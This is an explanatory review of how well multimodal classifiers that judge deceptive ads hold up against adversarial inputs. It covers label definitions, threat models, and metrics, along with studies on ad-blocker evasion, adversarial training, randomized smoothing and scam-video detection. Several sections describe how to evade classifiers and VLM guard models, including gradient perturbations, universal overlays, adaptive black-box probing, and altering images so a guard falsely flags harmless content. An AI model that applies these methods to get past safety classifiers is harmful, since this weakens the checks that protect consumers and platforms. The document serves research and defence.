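# Robustness of multimodal ad-credibility classifiers to adversarial and deceptive inputs

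## What an ad-credibility classifier judges and what it means to fool one

An ad-credibility classifier is a model that predicts whether an advertisement is deceptive or breaks a rule against deception, often with a score and a reason. Platforms use these classifiers to decide which ads may run, and regulators and researchers use them to look for deceptive ads that are already live. Most ads combine a picture or video with words, sometimes speech, and a link, so the classifiers are usually multimodal, meaning they take in several kinds of input, or modalities, at once.

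A classifier is robust if its decisions stay correct when someone is trying to make them wrong. Advertisers who profit from deception have a strong incentive to learn what a classifier rejects and change their ads to get past it. Researchers have seldom attacked ad-credibility classifiers directly, so much of the evidence comes from attacks on models that judge memes, news stories or social media posts. Those results apply only partly to ads.

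### One ad goes through review

A hypothetical ad promotes a weight-loss capsule. Its creative, the part users see, has before-and-after photographs of a customer and the caption "In a placebo-controlled trial, people who took the capsule lost an average of 12 pounds in eight weeks." Clicking the ad opens the landing page, where the seller describes the product and takes orders. In this example, the photographs are genuine, and the trial took place and had the result given in the caption.

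The seller submits the ad to Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, review starts automatically before an ad runs, usually ends within 24 hours and relies mainly on automated tools. It may cover the ad's images, video, text, targeting and landing page. A classifier can also use information about the advertiser. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on moderation in general, has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent content.

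What happens to these inputs inside the model? Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, describe the usual computation in three steps:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_1$ might be the photographs, $X_2$ the caption and $X_3$ the text of the landing page. An encoder $E_i$ turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Fusion combines these vectors into one, most simply by joining them end to end, though more elaborate versions use the content of one modality to guide how the model processes another. An output layer $g$ turns the combined vector into a decision.

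Many newer systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text together and answers in text. The policy can then go into the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation* joins a task instruction, a policy $P$ and the content $C$ into a single prompt $q$, and takes as its score the probability that the model gives to the label "violation":

$$s = P_\theta(y = 1 \mid q)$$

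*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for short-video ads at the Chinese company Kuaishou, requires a separate yes-or-no judgment on every policy, with a chain of reasoning for each.

A platform turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and blocking ads that score above it. Raising the threshold lets through more scams but rejects fewer honest ads. In practice, platforms often use more than one threshold and more than one model. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. Experts, with help from a language model, write short descriptions of images and mark each description as inside or outside the scope of a policy. The system then embeds the descriptions and each incoming ad image in the same vector space and looks for matches. If in-scope matches outnumber out-of-scope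 matches by a set margin, it flags the image automatically. If out-of-scope matches lead by a set margin, it treats the image as compliant. Images with some matches but no clear margin go to a fine-tuned large language model (LLM), and then to a human expert if the LLM's confidence is low. Finally, the system copies violation labels from flagged images to others that look like them.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes a funnel that selects images for LLM review, because running a large model on every ad is expensive. The funnel picks images similar to known violations, images from accounts with a record of violations and, in some cases, images that a smaller model scores above a threshold. A capsule ad with new photographs, from an account with no history, might never reach the LLM, so its seller would only have had to get past the selection stage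 to fool the system.

Meta can review an approved ad again after it goes live, and a seller whose ad is rejected can edit it and submit it as a new one.

### False, against the rules, or fraudulent

Whether the classifier should reject the capsule ad depends on what its labels mean, and studies of these systems tend to mix at least three meanings.

One possible label is whether the ad contains a false statement. We assume the capsule ad doesn't, so a fact-checker would have nothing to mark. Platforms use this kind of label. Meta, for example, prohibits ads with content that outside fact-checkers have debunked, under a rule separate from its rules on scams.

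Whether the ad breaks the platform's policy is a separate question, and the answer can change when the platform edits the policy. Meta's *Health and Wellness* policy lets supplement sellers illustrate the effect of using their product and show how long noticeable results take. It has no general ban on before-and-after pictures, but it forbids promises of a specific outcome within a set time without a disclaimer or qualifier. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a trial average of 12 pounds in eight weeks counts as a promise. Other parts of the policy have little to do with honesty. A truthful capsule ad would break the rules if its seller aimed it at 17-year-olds, or if it showed someone pinching a roll of fat in close-up.

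Fraud is harder to establish because it depends on what the seller knew and intended. Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making an untrue or misleading representation, knowing that it is or might be so, with the intent to make a gain or cause a loss. A seller who sincerely believes in a useless capsule may be spreading falsehoods without committing fraud. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposes guidance on how platforms should judge this in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annexes 9 to 11* (2026). Platforms would need "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of the offense, including the mental ones. Ofcom thinks a paid ad nearly always involves an intent to gain. Dishonesty requires evidence, much of which lies outside the ad's content, such as an account that shares a phone number or device with one that has already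 posted fraudulent ads, or an account name that people could mistake for a known brand's. A classifier that receives only the picture and caption can't use this outside evidence.

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) also proposes letting platforms that suspect fraud take a shortcut by checking the ad against their own advertising rules, as long as those rules cover the suspected fraud. Ofcom calls the result a "fraudulent advertising proxy". This is sensible for moderators with many ads to review, but it complicates research because a dataset of ads removed "for fraud" would mix judgments that an ad is fraudulent with judgments that it breaks a platform's rules.

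User opinion is another possible label. In *Characterizing and Measuring Misleading and Harmful Online Ads at Scale*, Zeng describes a gray area between acceptable and prohibited ads, where people dislike the content but no rule forbids it. Zeng's survey participants found ads for dietary supplements, among others, untrustworthy.

A mismatch between training and test labels can look like a lack of robustness. If engineers train a model on policy decisions and then test it on fact-checked claims, its accuracy can drop sharply even though no one has attacked it.

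### True parts, misleading whole

The capsule ad may pass the fact-checker and the policy reviewer, but it would probably count as misleading under consumer law, which defines the term more broadly. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, a practice can mislead through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct", provided that it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Leaving out material information also counts as misleading.

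In one example from the US Federal Trade Commission's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a marketer cites a double-blind, placebo-controlled study in which users of a supplement lost 12 pounds over eight weeks, significantly more than the control group did. But both groups also exercised and ate a restricted diet, so FTC staff conclude that the ad should make clear that buyers will have to do the same. The test under FTC law is what a reasonable consumer would take from the ad as a whole, whatever the seller intended. Pictures can also convey claims. In another of the FTC's examples, an elderly woman uses a walker in the "before" picture and dances with her husband in the "after" picture, which likely conveys a dramatic improvement in arthritis whatever the text says about "joint health".

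In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says it examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." A model with a separate encoder for each modality first processes the parts of an ad separately. Whether it then judges the ad as a whole depends on how it fuses the encoders' outputs and on what information those outputs contain.

Two of the FTC's examples differ in whether the ad contains the information needed to detect the deception. An ad for infant formula states that an added ingredient reduces colic, and beside the claim it prints a chart from a pediatric journal showing that colicky babies cry less as they get older. The chart is accurate but has nothing to do with the formula, so a model that compares the chart with the claim has a fair chance of detecting the deception. In the capsule ad, neither the photographs nor the caption shows that the trial participants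 dieted, and the landing page may not either. No fusion method can recover a fact that is in none of the inputs, so the model would need to have learned about the study in training or look it up.

The FTC notes that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable consumers "may glance only at the headline". A classifier, however, processes every line. If it gives a fine-print disclaimer as much weight as the headline, it could pass an ad that misleads most of the people who see it.

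### Altered ads and ads the model never understood

A deceptive ad can get past a classifier in two different ways. The classifier may be unable to detect what is wrong with the ad, or someone may have altered the ad to evade a classifier that would otherwise have flagged it.

Only the latter involves an adversarial input, which is an input that someone has altered in order to change the classifier's decision while keeping its effect on people. Jain and colleagues give the standard formalization. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each modality and looks for changes that produce the wrong output, subject to a limit on their size:

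$$X_{\text{adv}} = \{X_1 + \delta_1, \dots, X_n + \delta_n\}, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$$

The choice of $p$ determines how "size" is measured. With $p = \infty$, the attacker may change every pixel of the photograph, each by a tiny amount. With $p = 0$, the attacker may change only a limited number of pixels. For text, "adding" means swapping or editing words.

A deceptive input, by contrast, is an ad built to mislead people, whether or not anyone altered it to fool a classifier. If the classifier passes the unaltered capsule ad because it lacks information about the diet, that is a failure of understanding. To demonstrate a failure of robustness, a researcher needs both a version that the classifier catches and an altered version that it passes. Benchmarks of difficult deceptive ads usually lack such pairs. The pairs are rarely available on live platforms either, so the misses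 found there are a mixture of the two failures.

Advertisers also alter ads that don't deceive consumers. For example, the seller of a legitimate but restricted product might disguise an ad to get it approved. Meta's *Circumventing Systems* policy prohibits disguising an ad's content or landing page to get around review, and makes no exception for otherwise honest ads.

For ads, the size limit $\epsilon$ is a poor description of the attacker's constraints. An advertiser can reshoot the picture and rewrite the caption, which are changes far outside any pixel budget. But the altered ad still has to persuade people, and every edit that makes the claim vaguer or the picture harder to read risks losing customers. The law on deception has a similar condition. Under the FTC's standard, a misrepresentation counts only if it is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. An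 ad so watered down that nobody would act on it is no longer deceptive in this sense, so a classifier that lets it run has not made a mistake.

Requiring an altered ad to still convey its deceptive claim limits the attacker less than one might hope. Pixel changes too small for people to notice don't make an ad less persuasive. A scam may also be profitable with very few buyers, in which case its operator can use an ad that has lost most of its persuasive power. Anyone who reports a successful attack should still check with human readers that the altered ad conveys the deceptive claim.

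### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and can try. Jain and colleagues use the three usual levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and its gradients, which show what small changes to the input would move the score most. A gray-box attacker knows some components, such as the image encoder. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

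White-box attacks generally succeed most often, and researchers use them to measure the worst case. They are realistic when a regulator or a small platform runs a model that anyone can download. Gray-box attacks are often plausible too, because many companies build proprietary systems on public encoders. An advertiser on a large platform usually has only black-box access. Among the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mix several levels. Those studies cover multimodal language models in general, and most target assistants rather than ad reviewers.

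An attacker with only black-box access to an ad review system must submit an ad for each query. Each review may take a day, and a rejection can bring restrictions on the whole account. A sensible attacker would therefore test ads on a public model first and submit only those that fool it, hoping that the attack transfers to the review system. They would also revise after each rejection, which makes the attack adaptive. A test that leaves out these revisions probably overstates the classifier's robustness.

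### Counting the errors

Four counts describe a classifier's results. True positives (TP) are deceptive ads that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are deceptive ads that it misses. False positives (FP) are honest ads that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are honest ads that it passes. From these come

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

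Recall is the share of deceptive ads that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are right.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 ads, of which 1% are deceptive, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 deceptive ads. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 honest ads, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If attackers then find a way to hide half of the deceptive ads it used to catch, it catches only 4,500.

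| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive ads caught | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Deceptive ads missed | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Honest ads flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Precision | about 48% | about 31% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.5% |

Precision falls even though the classifier treats every honest ad as before. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hardly changes, and even a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%. The number of flags drops from 18,900 to 14,400, so a manager who watched only the length of the review queue might conclude that things were improving.

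The low share of deceptive ads drives these numbers. Write $\pi$ for that share, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, and precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

On a test set where half the ads are deceptive, the same classifier would have a precision of 98.9% instead of 48%. To reach 90% precision when 1% of ads are deceptive, it would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.1%. The 1% is only an illustration. Zeng classed over half of the ads on the news articles studied as problematic, but that category includes content farms and many other ads that aren't deceptive in any legal sense.

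Attacks have a measure of their own, the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that get the wrong decision and meet the test's conditions}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The meaning of an ASR depends on its denominator and on what counts as a success. In the example, the attack hides 4,500 of the 9,000 ads that the classifier used to catch, so its ASR is 50%. If the attackers instead try all 10,000 deceptive ads and count the 1,000 that the classifier already missed, they can report 55%, though the attack is no better. If human readers find that 1,500 of the 4,500 hidden ads no longer mislead anyone, counting only the rest as successes lowers the 50% to 33%.

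A more basic problem with recall on a live platform is that somebody has to find the deceptive ads the classifier missed. Luo and colleagues compared their system with an existing Google classifier on images related to tobacco, and reported precision of 90.8% against 89.1%. In place of true recall, they pooled the violating ads that either model found and reported each model's share of the pool. Their system found 63.4% and the older one 48.2%. These shares add up to 111.6%, so the two models had only about 12% of the pool in common, and each missed many ads that the other caught. True recall could be much lower for both, but measuring it would require people to review the ads that both models passed.

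## Pixel-level attacks on classifiers that recognise ads

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven image classifiers from visual ad blockers, which hide ads in a web browser. The classifiers' task was simpler than ad review because they only separated ads from other page content. An honest shoe ad and an ad for a fake cancer cure both counted as ads. These ad blockers are no longer in use, but the weakness behind the attacks also affects the image encoders in many ad-review systems.

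### What the ad blockers looked at

Most ad blockers use public lists of web addresses and pieces of page code that usually carry ads. Publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook kept scrambling the code behind its "Sponsored" label, so that readers saw the same word but the blockers' rules no longer matched it. Developers hoped that visual ad blockers, which recognise ads by their appearance, would end this cycle, since a publisher who changes how an ad looks risks annoying users or breaking the rules on disclosing ads.

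The tools differed in how much of the page they examined. Element-based blockers checked individual images from the page's code for a disclosure, such as the AdChoices logo that many ad networks place on their ads. Frame-based blockers classified a picture of one region, usually the box where an outside network's ad loads. Page-based blockers took a screenshot of the visible page and drew boxes around the ads. Adblock Plus was developing a page-based model called Sentinel but hadn't released it, so Tramèr and colleagues trained their own with the same architecture, using screenshots of news sites.

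Several parties had reasons to attack these ad blockers. Publishers, ad networks and advertisers wanted users to see their ads. A publisher might also plant an item that only an ad blocker would remove, to find out which visitors were running one. Any user who could post a picture might try to make the blocker hide someone else's post. The blocker ran on the user's own computer, so all of them could download and study it. This gave them white-box access, which is the best case for an attacker.

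### How many tiny changes add up

How does an attacker find a change that is too small to see but large enough to matter? Jain and colleagues write the search as an optimization problem, which for a single image is

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the right answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts the image to raise it, changing no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead minimizes the loss for that answer.

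A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it takes a picture of 10,000 gray pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "ad". Every weight is either +0.03 or −0.03, and a certain ad scores 3, which the usual logistic formula turns into a 95% probability of being an ad. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is about 5 steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary image files. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.0006, but there are 10,000 of them:

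$$\Delta s = -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -0.02 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.03 = -6$$

The score drops from 3 to −3, and the probability from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable mainly for this reason too. They first tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their images were tiny, so each pixel had to change by much more than in the example above, though people could still read the digits.

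In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of each pixel at that point, and moves every pixel in the harmful direction:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and pull back any pixel that has gone past the bound.

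### Seven detectors, nearly all attempts successful

Tramèr and colleagues collected images, frames and screenshots from ten popular news sites. They measured each classifier's ordinary errors before attacking it.

| Design | Classifier | Target | Missed, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element-based | Average hashing (image matching) | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | 100% |
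| Element-based | SIFT (image matching) | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | 100% |
| Element-based | Text recognition | AdChoices logo with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | 100% |
| Frame-based | YOLOv3 (object detector) | AdChoices logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Frame-based | ResNet (neural network) | Ad in a frame | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Frame-based | Percival (small neural network) | Large ad in a frame | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | 100% |
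| Page-based | YOLOv3 (object detector) | Ads in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | 2 | 95–100%, depending on the attack |

The samples are small, but the results are so lopsided that larger samples would probably produce similar ones. The ResNet classifier missed more than half of the unaltered ads, so most advertisers wouldn't have needed an attack to evade it. Average hashing is designed to ignore small changes in brightness, but it still failed because the researchers used a different kind of invisible edit.

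The page-based detector was the hardest target because its input is a screenshot to which several parties contribute, and none of them knows what the others will put there. The researchers therefore searched for one change that worked on many pages. A faint overlay computed from 200 screenshots hid every ad from the detector in 20 screenshots of other sites.

In *PERCIVAL*, Percival's developers Din, Tigas and colleagues (2019) disputed how much this mattered. They reported that their blocker agreed with EasyList, the most popular filter list, on 96.76% of 6,930 images, and argued that a model this small could be updated often enough to stay ahead of attackers. They spent nine minutes fine-tuning a replacement, which correctly classified all the images that Tramèr and colleagues had made to fool Percival. This is weak evidence of robustness because nobody attacked the replacement itself.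 Din and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough time and skill might make images that fool many models, but they expect updates to make evasion harder. Tramèr and colleagues expect the defender to have the larger burden, because retraining a model takes much more effort than computing a new attack.

### A detector that looked around the ad

Tramèr and colleagues also examined what their page-based detector used to find ads. They made a heat map of how strongly each pixel of a screenshot affected the output. The most influential pixels lay mostly around the ads. In what they call a preliminary study, they concluded that the model relied mainly on the page's layout and much less on the ad's picture.

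The training data may explain this. The researchers had replaced the ads on real news pages with a variety of other ads, so the area around each ad was a more consistent clue than the ad itself.

On BBC pages, the detector relied on the white strip beneath an ad, so a publisher could hide the ad by altering only that strip. This reliance made attacks harder for ad networks, which control the ad but not the page. The researchers found it hard to craft a single change that would hide any ad on any site, and settled for one that worked on the BBC's site. Din and colleagues found that Percival focused on the AdChoices logo when it was present, and an ad network can alter that logo.

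An ad-credibility classifier could learn similar shortcuts. If most of the scam ads in its training data had countdown timers, it might learn to detect timers and give little weight to the claims. It would then flag honest sellers who use timers, and scammers could evade it by dropping their timers, which is far easier for them than dropping their false promises.

### What an ad reviewer inherits

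The mathematics of pixel-level attacks applies to any image classifier with usable gradients. Jain and colleagues explain that multimodal models often use image encoders that other researchers trained on images alone, and inherit those encoders' weaknesses. If an altered picture fools the encoder, it passes misleading information to the fusion stage and the rest of the model.

Attackers are in a weaker position against a large platform than against an ad blocker. The platform keeps its model on its own servers and can take hours over a decision, whereas the ad blocker had to decide almost instantly on a home computer. A 100% success rate with white-box access shows that the weakness exists, but not how often advertisers could get altered ads past Meta or Google.

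### Training on attacks

The most common defense is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part of adversarial training is the attacker's problem, and the outer part chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the classifier's average loss under attack. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the retrained model misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a platform couldn't rely on low confidence to send such images to a human.

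Adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, so engineers estimate its benefit by attacking the trained model as hard as they can. A better attack may lower the estimate. The training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 30 adversarially trained models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 73.1%, about 8.5 points below that of conventionally trained models with the same or closely related architectures. Under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255, their accuracy fell to 46.7%. Results are better on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in only ten categories. The most robust model there classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps.

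These percentages don't translate directly into error rates for ads. But when nearly all ads are honest, a classifier that becomes slightly less accurate can wrongly flag many of them. In the earlier example of a million ads, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point would double the number of wrongful flags.

After a decade of such work, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Tramèr, described robustness to small bounded changes as "largely unsolved to this day" in *Position* (2025).

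### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does offer a proof. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, restate the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \, P\big(f(x+z) = y\big), \quad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

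Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change shorter than $R$ can alter the vote, because a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it. Engineers estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

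The radius is often very small. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of copies in agreement, $R$ is about 1.16, measured as Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives a distance of 1.52, so the guarantee doesn't cover even that barely visible change.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the original analysis uses 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Google already finds it too costly to run a large model even once on every ad. Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth as many copies can be enough, with little loss. They also adapt the method to content moderation. A VLM answers for each noisy copy, a second model classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and the majority label is the final result. The guarantee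 doesn't cover attacks that change both the picture and the accompanying text, because the method assumes the text stays fixed.

The proof also covers only the stability of the classifier's decisions, not their correctness. If a smoothed classifier wrongly passes a deceptive ad, it is guaranteed to pass every slightly altered version too.

### An advertiser can start again

Tramèr and colleagues thought that a bound on pixel changes suited ad blocking unusually well. An ad network has to get a particular client's ad onto a particular page, and can't keep trying new ads until one gets past the blocker. A scammer can keep trying, and can reshoot the whole picture each time instead of staying within a pixel bound.

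Rando and colleagues call resistance to bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For ads, this may overstate the importance of such resistance, because a scammer who can redesign the picture may never need a pixel attack.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that resist small changes to an image also classify larger changes more as people do. The study used an image generator to search for pictures that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers would confidently place in different categories, such as lion and race car. Then 60 people chose between the same two categories. Each classifier agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

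The four models' agreement with people had to average about 50%, because whenever two models disagreed about a picture and a person had to side with one of them, exactly one model matched the person. The chance result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others. A better test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

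The experiment used pictures of animals and vehicles, and nobody has repeated it with ads. The search also needed the models' probabilities, whereas an advertiser usually sees only an approval or a rejection. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a model made robust to tiny changes will classify a redesigned picture as a person would.

### Making an honest ad look bad

The same optimization can produce false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an altered picture posted by one Facebook user could make their page-based detector mark another user's neighboring post as an ad and hide it. This works because the detector uses the whole screenshot when it draws each box. Din and colleagues pointed out that Percival classifies each image separately, so one picture can't affect the classification of another.

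In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, Shi, Yin and colleagues studied false alarms in guard models, which are VLMs that screen what users send to an AI system, label it safe or unsafe and name the type of violation. In their scenario, an attacker alters harmless pictures and spreads them online. Other people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, which the guard then blocks. The attacker has full access to the guard but can't know what text will accompany the picture.

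The attack works mainly on the picture, moving the guard's internal representation of a harmless image toward those of varied unsafe images. Using many unsafe images keeps the attack from overfitting to features specific to one of them. A second loss term raises the probability that the guard outputs "unsafe" when given the picture with sample requests.

The researchers sampled 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections and altered them to attack four guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. The guards raised false alarms on the original photographs at most 0.4% of the time. At the larger of two limits on pixel changes, the altered photographs triggered false alarms in 75.6% to 85.9% of tests with realistic new requests, and in 94.8% to 98.9% of tests with requests the attacker had used to prepare the picture.

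An attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reported. Llama Guard labeled harmless pictures as violent crime in 80.6% of tests where that was the attacker's target, and as sex-related crime in 79.8% of tests targeting that label. Ordinary image processing weakened the attack only slightly. At the smaller bound, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate against Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and a simple smoothing filter, the most effective of three treatments, cut it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues claim that the changes are invisible, but they support this with sample pictures and a computed measure of visual similarity, which is weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

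The attack rarely transfers between guards. Images made to fool one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to differences between the guards' image encoders. They note that a competing service could therefore disrupt a rival's guard without harming its own.

Suppose a shoe retailer's landing page displays customers' photographs, and a competitor uploads an altered one. If the ad reviewer checks the page with a guard that the competitor can download, it might reject the retailer's ad for violence. The retailer would see nothing wrong with the page and nothing obvious to fix. A human reviewer would probably clear the ad on appeal, but perhaps only after the advertised sale had ended, and repeated rejections could lead to account restrictions. An altered stock photograph or supplier's picture could do the same damage.

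Nobody has tested this on ads. A competitor without access to the platform's guard would have to rely on transfer, and the results above suggest that transfer would usually fail, though it might work better if the platform used a public image encoder. Making an ad look deceptive may also be harder than making it look violent, because violent pictures share many visual features, while a deceptive ad can look just like an honest one.

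Because the attack transfers so poorly, a platform could require two guards with different encoders to agree before it rejects an ad automatically. That would stop most of these false alarms, at least until attackers learned to target both guards at once. But it would also help scammers, who would then need to fool only one guard.

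## Whether checking text and image together helps: scam videos on YouTube

The attacks on ad blockers and guard models altered only pictures. Ads also contain words, and a classifier that uses both might still catch a scam when the seller has disguised only one. *Beyond Metadata* (Kulsum, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on scam videos from YouTube. Altering a video's text or frames reduced the accuracy of the combined model, VidScamNet, by only 1% to 3%, compared with up to 33% for a text-only model and up to 30% for a frames-only model. Earlier experiments with memes, fake news and other social media posts were much less encouraging.

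The YouTube videos promote free gift cards, game currency or trading software, and send viewers to another site to claim the offer, much as an ad would. But they aren't paid ads, and their uploaders don't go through ad review. VidScamNet also has less information than an ad reviewer might, because it isn't given the uploader's account history and doesn't open the links.

### Three collections of scams

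Kulsum and colleagues merged three video collections from earlier research, covering giveaway scams, get-rich-quick schemes and bots that supposedly make money by trading cryptocurrency. They rechecked the videos labeled as scams and relabeled 55 of them as honest, including cooking videos and fishing vlogs. The final dataset has 3,839 videos. They trained their models on 500 scams and 1,000 other videos and kept the remaining 2,339, including 449 scams, for testing.

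Three researchers also watched 200 of the videos in full, including 120 scams, and noted where the signs of deception appeared. Every scam had visible signs, such as a web address or QR code on the screen or a fake "human verification" step. In 103 of them, the title or description also showed signs of deception, while the other 17 had harmless-looking text. One of these had a title that named a type of trading bot, and its frames showed an invitation to join a private Telegram channel and buy one. Speech was less useful because 74 of the 120 scams had only background music.

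When the annotators couldn't tell whether a linked site or app was legitimate, they used two link-checking services, but VidScamNet can't look anything up.

### A verdict and then a reason

VidScamNet is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Video-7B, a VLM that anyone can download. An image encoder processes 64 frames spaced evenly through the video, and a language model reads the result together with the title and description. Kulsum and colleagues compare models mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high:

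$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Video had an F1 of only 17% from the frames alone. GPT-4o reached 75% without training on the task, though on just 100 videos. Current models would probably do better.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-Video with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices were about 0.7% of the model's size. Each training example contains a video, a question about whether it is a scam, and seven criteria from YouTube's policy on spam, deceptive practices and scams. The criteria include promises of fast money that lure viewers off YouTube, links to sites that may spread malware or collect personal information, and impersonation. The target answer is a yes or no, followed by a reason based on the criteria.

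Training on 100 videos with human-written reasons gave an F1 of only 55.71%, so the researchers had GPT-4o write reasons for 1,300 more. The prompt stated whether each video was a scam, so GPT-4o only had to justify a known answer. On 60 scam videos that people had also annotated, GPT-4o's reasons agreed fully with theirs in 53 cases and partly in the other 7.

VidScamNet outputs its verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation can't improve that verdict. Any gain in accuracy from explanations must come from training on them. The explanation may still help a moderator check the verdict.

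### What the second modality added

The table gives results on the 2,339 test videos. BERT is a much smaller language model that reads only text. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Input | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scams missed (of 449) | Honest videos flagged (of 1,890) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcript | BERT | 65.38% | 79.51% | 71.76% | 92 | 189 |
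| Title and description | BERT | 70.75% | 83.52% | 76.61% | 74 | 155 |
| Title, description and transcript | BERT | 71.35% | 85.97% | 77.98% | 63 | 155 |
| Frames | LLaVA-Video | 76.81% | 82.63% | 79.61% | 78 | 112 |
| Frames, title and description | LLaVA-Video | 71.36% | 92.65% | 80.62% | 33 | 167 |
| Frames, title and description, with reasons (VidScamNet) | LLaVA-Video | 76.16% | 91.09% | 82.96% | 40 | 128 |

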